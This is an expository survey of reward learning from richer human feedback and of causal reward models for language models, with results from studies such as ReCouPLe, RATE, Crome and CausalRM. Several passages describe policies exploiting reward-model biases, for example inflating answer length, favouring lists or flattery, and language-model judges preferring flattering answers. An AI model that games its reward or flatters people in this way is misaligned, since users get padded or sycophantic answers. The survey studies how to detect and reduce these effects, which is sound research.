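Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a simulated car to drive through the same traffic and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible for their preference. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. The choice gives one bit of information, and naming one of the seven features can add as many as 2.8 more.

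The learner assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. If $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two recordings in feature $f$, $\theta_f$ is that feature's weight, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people answer, the probability that they name $f$ is

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i |\Delta_i|}}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the owners of the corridor robot care only about size, with a weight of 2.2. They will name size 90% of the time when shown a large red box and a small blue one. If they cared only about colour, they would name size 10% of the time. One such answer therefore changes the odds between the two explanations by a factor of nine. A choice between a large blue box and a small red one would change the odds by the same factor, but naming a feature lets the owners distinguish the explanations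 without seeing a large blue box.

In the study, ten students each answered 20 questions with the feature part and 20 without it. Basu and colleagues learned a reward from each set and showed the students how the resulting cars would drive in ten new situations. The students chose the car trained with feature answers 74% of the time. The result shows that richer questions provide more information per question, but not whether they provide more per minute, because each question with a feature part required two answers.

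In a pilot test, people also chose more consistently when they had to name a feature. For two recordings whose rewards differ by 0.5, the fitted models predict that people pick the better one 94% of the time with feature questions and 69% without. Basu and colleagues suggest this may be because their algorithm selects pairs that differ in very few features when it can ask about them.

In simulations, the learner did better when people could answer "I don't know" to the feature part. It did much worse when it also tried to predict these answers and avoid the questions that would produce them.

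### Learning from what people leave out

Someone who says they chose a box for its size also implies that its colour didn't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this to create training data, by swapping the features the person did not mention between the two options and keeping the person's choice. If someone picks a large red box over a small blue one "because it is larger", the method adds the missing comparison, in which they pick a large blue box over a small red one.

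The number of generated comparisons grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. In Peng and colleagues' main test, people choose between mushrooms with six features, such as colour, shape and smell. If a person mentions one feature and the mushrooms differ in all six, the other five can be swapped in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways. All 31 comparisons are based on the same statement, so they are only as reliable as that statement. Suppose the owners mainly want large boxes but also slightly prefer light ones, and mention only size. Swapping the weights while keeping the choice teaches the model to be indifferent between two boxes of the same size but different weights. To limit such errors, Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair, and don't assume that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant everywhere.

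The full method also asks people to compare the two mushrooms on each feature separately, for example whether they prefer the colour of A or B. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on whole-mushroom and single-feature comparisons, with equal weights in the experiments. With simulated answers, combining feature comparisons with swaps took the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The combination also beat plain comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions real people had written.

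Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people in three groups of twelve. Everyone judged 30 pairs. One group gave only choices, the second added feature comparisons, and the third added both feature comparisons and descriptions. The rewards learned from descriptions were again the most accurate. The group with feature comparisons took significantly longer than the group with only choices (p = 0.03) and was more frustrated (p = 0.01). The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant difference in time (p = 0.41) or frustration (p = 0.19).

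Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions add no significant effort, but their study is weak evidence that descriptions take no extra effort. The third group did all the work of the second and also wrote descriptions, yet only the second was slower. Differences between the people in each group may explain this. With twelve people per group, a test like this would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. The participants also knew exactly which features mattered, because the researchers gave them reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score instead of asking for their own tastes.

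Both methods need a list of features that people can understand, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them. Peng and colleagues mention someone who prefers footballs to basketballs without caring about bounce, colour or size in themselves. Such a person could not answer the feature questions sensibly.

### Using a reason as a direction

ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), accepts reasons in ordinary sentences and needs no list of features. It works as follows:

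1. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, converts the task description into a list of numbers, the vector $\theta$. It converts the person's reason into another vector, $\psi$.
2. A trainable network converts each recording $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length. The recording's reward is $r(\tau) = \phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$, the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. The method splits the recording's vector into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

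$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

4. The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel\cdot\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp\cdot\theta$.
5. Training adjusts the network so that $r_\parallel$ alone predicts the person's choice through the Bradley-Terry formula.

A further penalty discourages the model from using $r_\perp$ to explain the choice. Let $d_\parallel$ and $d_\perp$ be the preferred recording's lead in each part of the reward. The equality variant, ReCouPLe-EC, adds $d_\perp^2$ to the training loss, so the best value for $d_\perp$ is zero. The inequality variant, ReCouPLe-IC, adds

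$$-\log\frac{e^{d_\parallel}}{e^{d_\parallel}+e^{d_\perp}} \;-\; \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_\parallel+d_\perp)}},$$

which favours a larger lead along the reason than at right angles to it, while the total still has to predict the choice. Both variants also limit the share of the reward that $r_\parallel$ can take, so that the network doesn't simply move everything into it.

Suppose size gives the large red box a lead of 1.2 along the direction of the reason "it is larger", and colour gives it a lead of 1.0 at right angles to that direction. The total of 2.2 correctly predicts that the owners choose it 90% of the time. If the colours are swapped, the total falls to 0.2 and the prediction to 55%. The equality variant pushes the lead from colour towards zero and raises the lead from size. Once size gives a lead of 2.2 and colour gives none, the model predicts 90% with either colouring.

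The inequality variant suits recordings that differ in several ways. If a person prefers a recording for the robot's firmer grip, but the robot also gets closer to the goal, the equality variant would wrongly teach the model that this progress has no value.

These formulas don't force the network to put size on the axis for "it is larger". If every large cube were red, a network that put redness there could reach an equally low training loss. The experiments avoid this by training on several tasks together. The larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others, but the reason is always the same, so size is the simplest feature that fits them all. The method therefore relies partly on variation between tasks, as invariant causal prediction relies on differences between environments.

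### How much the reasons helped

In the main tests, a simulated arm must handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube is red for picking and pulling, and blue for placing and pushing. A program generated 1,000 comparisons per task, each with the reason "the cube is larger". The table shows how often each model gave the preferred recording a higher reward after the researchers swapped the colours, averaged over three runs. The column "simple use of reasons" gives results for an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method that scores the reason separately without splitting the reward. The last row comes from a different test, described below.

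| Test | No reasons | Simple use of reasons | ReCouPLe-EC | ReCouPLe-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick (trained on 2 tasks) | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Place (2 tasks) | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| Pick (4 tasks) | 70.7% | 70.0% | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| Push (4 tasks) | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Place (4 tasks) | 84.0% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 80.7% |
| Pull (4 tasks) | 90.7% | 91.3% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
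| Unseen task | 54.7% | 55.3% | 66.3% | 62.7% |

The equality variant helped most on Pick, where the model without reasons did little better than guessing. On Pull, both variants did worse than both alternatives. The inequality variant gave no clear benefit in these tests. Most of the gain came from the penalty on $r_\perp$. Without that penalty, average accuracy in the two-task test fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71% for the model without reasons.

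The benefit was larger when the models learned from camera images. After training on two tasks, the model without reasons was right on 16.7% of the colour-swapped Pick comparisons, which means it was mostly judging by colour. ReCouPLe-EC was right on 70.7%, and on 96.0% after training on four tasks. It also beat the alternatives on Pull when learning from images.

Giving reasons for only 25% of the pairs worked almost as well as giving them for all pairs, with an accuracy of 78.3% on Pick. This is to be expected, because every pair had the same reason, and repeating it adds no new information about what the person wants. Replacing that one reason with sixteen paraphrases, such as "cube is bigger", raised accuracy on Pick from 82.0% to 86.7%.

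The last row of the table comes from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The models were trained on 6,000 comparisons from three tasks, with reasons such as "lifts puck cleanly", and were then tested on recordings of a fourth. Accuracy on the fourth task was 54.7% without reasons and 66.3% with them. The test set for that task had only 100 pairs, so the sampling error is about five percentage points. On one of the three training tasks, both variants that used reasons did worse than the model without them (84.3% and 82.3%, against 89.3%).

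All the preferences and reasons were synthetic, and all the tests were run in simulation. For Meta-World, the program calculated how much each part of the true reward contributed to the difference between two recordings, and usually gave a large contributor as the reason. Real people may give vague reasons or name something that did not influence them. The paper acknowledges that reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

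### Saving labels without a causal model

A learner also needs fewer labels if it asks better questions. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of clips in which a robot arm moves a lot and in clearly different directions, because people find it hard to compare two clips in which little happens. The method also gives the robot a bonus for visiting places that are common in the preferred clips but that it has rarely visited. On a task of locking a door, it succeeded nearly every time after 250 answers, while the alternatives needed 1,000 or more. Over six tasks, it averaged 97% success, compared with 70% for the best alternative. A program that read the true reward, not people, gave all the answers. Ni and colleagues used a real arm only to run the finished policies.

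In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how often people cannot decide between two options. Five people watched pairs of short videos of a four-legged robot and judged which one was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. They answered "can't decide" around 60% of the time when the two were about equally close, and never when the difference was large.

DAPPER learns to predict which pairs people can tell apart and queries those pairs more often. It also trains a new policy from scratch after each round of ten questions, because a policy that continues from the last one tends to produce similar behaviour. With a simulated judge based on the study, it needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods, though still hundreds. The drawback is the computation, since each round took 12 to 13 minutes of training, while a person would need about 70 seconds to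 answer the ten questions.

Experimental design, a branch of statistics, treats the choice of questions as a mathematical problem. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each pair by a vector $x$ of the differences between its recordings. Their algorithm collects a batch of pairs and repeatedly selects the one that most increases the determinant of

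$$V = \lambda I + \sum x x^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a small constant. The determinant is large when the questions cover every direction in which the features can vary. Take $\lambda = 1$ and 100 comparisons of a large red box with a small blue one, each with $x = (1, 1)$ for size and colour. The determinant is 201. Another comparison of the same kind would raise it to 203, but one with swapped colours, $x = (1, -1)$, would raise it to 603. The algorithm therefore picks the swapped pair without any notion of cause, provided that such a pair is in the batch and that colour is among its features.

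In a simulated pole-balancing task, versions of this algorithm used at most 150 synthetic comparisons and performed about as well as an agent that received the true reward 4.9 million times. This saved labels but not environment steps, since the preference learner ran 30 rounds of 30 PPO updates each, while the other agent seems to have needed only 50 in total. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also cite a proof that in the worst case, no choice of questions can greatly reduce the number of answers needed.

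Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such designs reduce uncertainty even where it no longer matters. An estimate that answer A scores 1 to 5 points higher than answer B is enough to tell which one people prefer, but a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for another pair is not, even though it is narrower. Their method collects labels for pairs of the second kind. They prove a bound on the number of labels needed that depends on how closely matched the pairs in a particular dataset are, and report better results than earlier methods on real preference data for language models.

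This advice is compatible with SENIOR and DAPPER, which look for easy questions, because a question can be hard for the model but easy for the person. With swapped colours, the size and colour explanations predict opposite choices. A learner that finds both equally likely can only guess, but the owners hardly hesitate, and their answer provides 0.53 bits about which explanation is right. Two identical boxes also leave the learner guessing, but the answer provides no information. Near-ties take many answers to resolve directly. If people prefer one option 52.5% of the time, it takes about 1,500 answers to that question alone to be reasonably sure which option they prefer, and the result does little to improve a policy.

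### Is a well-chosen question an experiment?

When an algorithm chooses a question to distinguish between two explanations, it intervenes on what the person sees. It selects the pair to show using only recorded data, so no hidden taste can influence both the pair and the answer. In the hospital example, hidden tastes influenced both because doctors and patients wrote their own questions.

But the question may not isolate one feature. Suppose again that red boxes tend to be heavier and the robot doesn't record weight. The algorithm shows the owners a large blue box and a small red one, and they choose the small red one. They may have chosen it because they like red or because they like heavy boxes. Repainting a box would be a proper experiment on colour, because it changes the colour but not the weight.

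If the reward is a weighted sum and the learner sees every feature that matters, it can separate the features' effects using many pairs that each vary several features at once, as agricultural trials do with fertiliser and water. Basu and colleagues use pairs that differ in few features, which makes it less likely that a hidden feature explains the preference. SENIOR and DAPPER instead favour recordings that differ in many respects, which are often easy to judge but hard to interpret.

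Changing a single feature is simple for a box in a simulator but much harder for a recorded movement, because speed, smoothness and distance change together. A language model can write the altered version of a text.

A stated reason is a person's report about the cause of their own choice, not an experiment, and it could be wrong. The owners might say "because it is larger" and still favour red. A few comparisons with swapped colours would test that claim. Reasons and well-chosen questions therefore work best together, because the reason suggests which feature to vary and the comparison checks whether the reason is right.

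### Counting minutes as well as comparisons

Giving a reason takes longer than clicking on a preferred option, so a method that needs fewer comparisons may still need more of a person's time. ReCouPLe's results allow a rough calculation of this trade-off. The table shows accuracy with swapped colours after training on two tasks.

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
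| Pick, no reasons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Pick, ReCouPLe-EC | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Place, no reasons | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Place, ReCouPLe-EC | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

People in the DAPPER study took about seven seconds per answer. At that speed, 2,000 comparisons take almost four hours and 200 take 23 minutes. On Pick, 200 comparisons with reasons gave better results than 2,000 without, so people could spend a minute on each reason and still save time. On Place, 500 comparisons without reasons slightly outperformed 200 with them, so giving reasons would be worthwhile only if each took less than about ten seconds.

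The calculation assumes that people write a new reason for every pair. In this test they could have written "the cube is larger" once and applied it to every pair, with almost no effort. Where reasons vary, as in Meta-World, people would have to think about each one. The ReCouPLe paper suggests asking for reasons only where they would help most, but leaves this to future work.

Asking people to compare individual features multiplies the number of answers they must give. For mushrooms with six features, each pair requires seven answers, one for each feature and one for the overall choice, so 30 pairs require 210 answers. Questions that people can't answer also take time. If 60% of questions end in "can't decide", 100 questions provide only 40 usable choices. An algorithm that avoids such questions therefore saves effort that doesn't show up in a count of labels.

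Somebody also has to prepare the features. Kadokawa and colleagues say that DAPPER's performance depends on carefully designed features, and Basu and colleagues needed seven that ordinary drivers could understand. This work is worthwhile if many people will use the same list, but for one robot with two owners it could take longer than the comparisons it saves. The two studies that learned rewards from real people's richer answers, by Basu and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, compared results after equal numbers of questions, not equal amounts of time.

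## Causal reward models for language models

Changing only one feature of a text is harder than changing only the color of a box. To test whether people or reward models rate lists more highly, someone must turn a paragraph into a list without adding or removing facts. Language models can now do this cheaply, and researchers use such rewrites to measure which features affect a reward model's scores and to train better reward models.

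### From human choices to a taste for lists

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model whose only input was formatting would fit the first figure by scoring formatted answers ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, higher. It would then add those points to every list, even one made up of false statements.

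The choices alone don't show whether people like lists or whether well-informed answers also tend to be well organised. Causal reward models usually assume the second explanation:

| Variable | Direct causes |
|---|---|
| Quality, such as accuracy and relevance | Question, answer |
| Style, such as length, formatting and flattery | Answer |
| The person's choice | Quality of both answers |
| The reward model's score | Quality, style |

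On this view, the model mistakenly learns the arrow from style to the score because style and quality are correlated in the training data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues checked the assumption by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asking three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. People favoured added lists about as much as the reward models did, so that arrow may not be a mistake. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. The reward models favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people did.

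Small errors in the reward grow when a policy is trained to maximise it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that one model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens during training with GRPO. Rescaling the rewards to discourage padding kept answers at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model had not needed the extra length.

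### Rewriting twice

A simple measure of length bias is the correlation between a reward model's scores and the lengths of the answers. This correlation doesn't show how much of the score is due to length, because longer answers may also be more complete. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 after its own correction.

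Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead estimate an average treatment effect, the average change in score if one attribute of an answer changed and everything else stayed the same. They use a language model to rewrite the answers. Its rewrites have side effects, because it tends to correct typing errors, for example, even when told to change nothing else. RATE therefore rewrites every answer twice:

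1. If an answer has the attribute, the language model removes it, which produces $y'$.
2. The language model then restores the attribute in $y'$, which produces $y''$.
3. The estimated effect is $R(x,y'') - R(x,y')$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and $x$ the question.

If an answer lacks the attribute, the procedure adds it and then removes it. It compares the scores of the two rewritten texts and does not use the original answer's score.

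Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. The first rewrite changed the opening and also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. The second restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer of 0. As they added more errors, RATE's average estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from it.

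The proof that side effects cancel assumes that they are the same whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Corrected spelling satisfies both assumptions. They are more doubtful when the attribute is length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one. RATE would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length.

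Even so, RATE found much smaller effects of length in leading reward models than simple comparisons did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be largely an artefact of poor measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers with the same procedure and found that models favoured the wordier one about 60% of the time, which suggests a moderate bias.

### Crome: teaching a reward model what should matter

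Earlier methods, such as the one in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), penalise a reward model for relying on a particular attribute that somebody has to name first, such as length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which starts from the attributes that ought to matter.

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and clarity.
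2. It rewrites answers to change one of these attributes. A good answer might now give the wrong advice about food in the same tone, and the original wins that comparison. A weak answer might become accurate, and the new version wins.
3. A program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question, for example about train times, and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so a difference in length or polish should earn nothing.
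4. A standard reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. A new reward model trains on the original and the remaining new pairs.

If $\Delta$ is the first answer's lead in score, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the winner comes first in each preference, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Each tie contributes 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points, so training pushes tied answers towards equal scores.

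Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the problem, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of irrelevant attributes. The proof assumes that changing a real cause of quality does not change the irrelevant attributes, but in practice a clearer answer is often longer. The ties are meant to correct for this, because the same two answers, which still differ in length, are also paired with a question that neither answers, and labelled a tie. But a neural network could learn to ignore style in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

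The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs of answers in which the better one is known. All three reward models start from the language model Gemma-2-9B and take both answers as input together. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
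| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

When the models scored each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM shrank to 2 points, and Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters the test pairs in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome did best on 21 of these. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%, so most of its lead over RRM came from being more accurate on the original pairs.

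Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write $N$ answers to each question and used the reward model to pick the best one, without training a policy on the reward. GPT-4 then compared Crome's picks with those of the standard reward model. With four answers to choose from, Crome won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9%. With 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. There were fewer ties with 32 answers, but in both cases Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties.

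### CausalRM: splitting the internal representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use no rewrites. A reward model normally turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and computes the score from that. Their method, CausalRM, first splits $h$ into two smaller lists. One, $z^c$, should contain what determines the reward, and the other, $z^n$, everything else. The score depends only on $z^c$. The training loss has five parts:

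$$L = L_{pref} + \lambda_1 L_{KL}^{c} + \lambda_2 L_{rec} + \lambda_3 L_{KL}^{n} - \lambda_4 L_{adv}.$$

- $L_{pref}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss for scores computed from $z^c$.
- $L_{KL}^{c}$ and $L_{KL}^{n}$ limit how much information each list can hold, by penalising its distance from random noise.
- $L_{rec}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both lists together, which discourages the model from discarding information.
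- $L_{adv}$ is the loss of a second network that tries to predict people's choices from $z^n$. That network tries to reduce this loss, while the part of the model that creates the lists tries to increase it.

These losses sort information by whether it predicts the recorded choices, not whether it caused them. Suppose people tended to choose the longer answer because it was more accurate. Length then predicts their choices, so $L_{pref}$ favours keeping it in $z^c$, and $L_{adv}$ penalises leaving it in $z^n$. Length will drop out of $z^c$ only if accuracy predicts the choices so well that length adds too little to justify the space it takes up. This requires $h$ to contain every quality that people care about, and the data to include enough answers that are long but inaccurate, or short but accurate.

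In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show how reward models perform when such cases are scarce. They trained ordinary reward models on answers whose true reward depended on truthfulness and on how well the answer followed instructions. When these two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the models were right on 64.5% of pairs from a test set in which the qualities were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy on such pairs fell to 57.8%, although it stayed above 67% on pairs like those in training. The natural correlation in that dataset is 0.63.

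They also tested an adversarial network like CausalRM's on data in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The network helped when each group had judged at least a few questions of the other group's usual type. When neither group had, accuracy on such questions was below 55% with or without the network.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test where its losses give little reason to expect success. Yang and colleagues took a set of human comparisons and added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. On test pairs where the phrase gave no information about which answer was preferred, the standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on the clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. Limiting the information in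 $z^c$ may have been enough to exclude the phrase, but the experiment doesn't establish why CausalRM worked.

### What trained policies gain

Yang and colleagues also trained policies on their rewards with PPO. The table gives the share of mathematics problems that the policies solved, averaged over the benchmarks in each group.

| Reward model | Familiar kinds of problem | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
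| No reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM limits information as CausalRM does but does not split it. It predicted preferences almost as accurately as the standard reward model, yet the policy trained with it became much worse than the untrained one. As in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, accuracy on recorded choices is a poor guide to how a policy will exploit the reward. GoalRM achieved most of CausalRM's gain without trying to separate causes from coincidences. In open-ended conversation, another language model preferred CausalRM's policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the standard reward model's policy in 12.1%.

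*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one reward bias may only lead the policy to exploit another. It also cites evidence that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the training pairs but substantially on the trained policy's answers.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, correct the policy directly. They wrote about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person mentioned. Their reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person, so average scores could differ between two prompts even when the answers were equally good. Their method therefore swaps the demographic words and scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. If the answers written for a woman average 6 points and those written for a man average 7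 after the swap, the man has received better answers, and the method penalises the gap. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning widened such gaps, while their method narrowed them and preserved overall quality.

### Fewer labels or better use of the same ones

None of these experiments shows how many human judgements a causal reward model saves. To measure that, researchers would have to train the causal model on sets of judgements of different sizes and find the smallest set with which it performs as well as an ordinary reward model trained on the full set.

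DynaCF (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of a fixed set of preference pairs. It uses simple rules to remove surface features such as formatting from the preferred answer, without changing the content, and measures how much that answer's score lead over the rejected one changes. Pairs with large changes get less weight in training. On the hardest part of one benchmark, this raised a small model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% with no new labels. The weights must be updated as the model learns; when they were fixed before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%.

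In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's scores. They tested each reason by adding the feature it cites to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. Even their best version's reasons moved the score as predicted in both directions less than half the time. They then created new training pairs by adding suspect features to rejected answers and, as a useful control, compared these with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

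| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B, reward hacking | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, judging biases | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| FsfairX, reward hacking | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX, judging biases | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |

On the reward-hacking test, more than half of the improvement came from extra training on ordinary pairs. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on the test of judging biases. A study like Crome's, which compares an enlarged dataset with the original, cannot separate the effect of extra training from the effect of the targeted pairs.

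The largest reported saving in labels comes from a method without a causal model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the language model as each choice arrives, and request labels for the answers whose rewards would be most informative to learn. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary training on 200,000.

### Whose judgement the rewrites add

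Rewriting text with a language model costs little. Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60, or a quarter of a cent per review, while Bharadwaj and colleagues paid people $1 per submission. But every artificial pair also depends on a judgment about what makes an answer better, which comes from the language model or whoever instructs it.

People supplied very little of the judgement in Crome's experiments. The original preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash listed the attributes and rewrote the answers, and GPT-4 judged the selected answers. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters beyond the language model's own knowledge, but the loss of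 about half the lead suggests that this knowledge matters about as much.

Language models' judgments can differ systematically from people's. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used three leading models as judges, the models chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. A reward model trained on those judgments would give flattering answers higher scores, even though its users don't prefer them.

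Researchers can also be wrong about which features are irrelevant. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct five biases in reward models by adding each feature, such as vagueness or jargon, to rejected answers and training the models to rank the altered answers below the preferred ones. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did. A list of suspect features by He and colleagues, which GPT-5.5 helped to filter, includes stating a precise range of uncertainty, which improves an answer unless the range is invented.

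Human checks could catch such errors before training. Three votes on each of 100 rewritten pairs would take 300 judgements per feature, far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical preference dataset.
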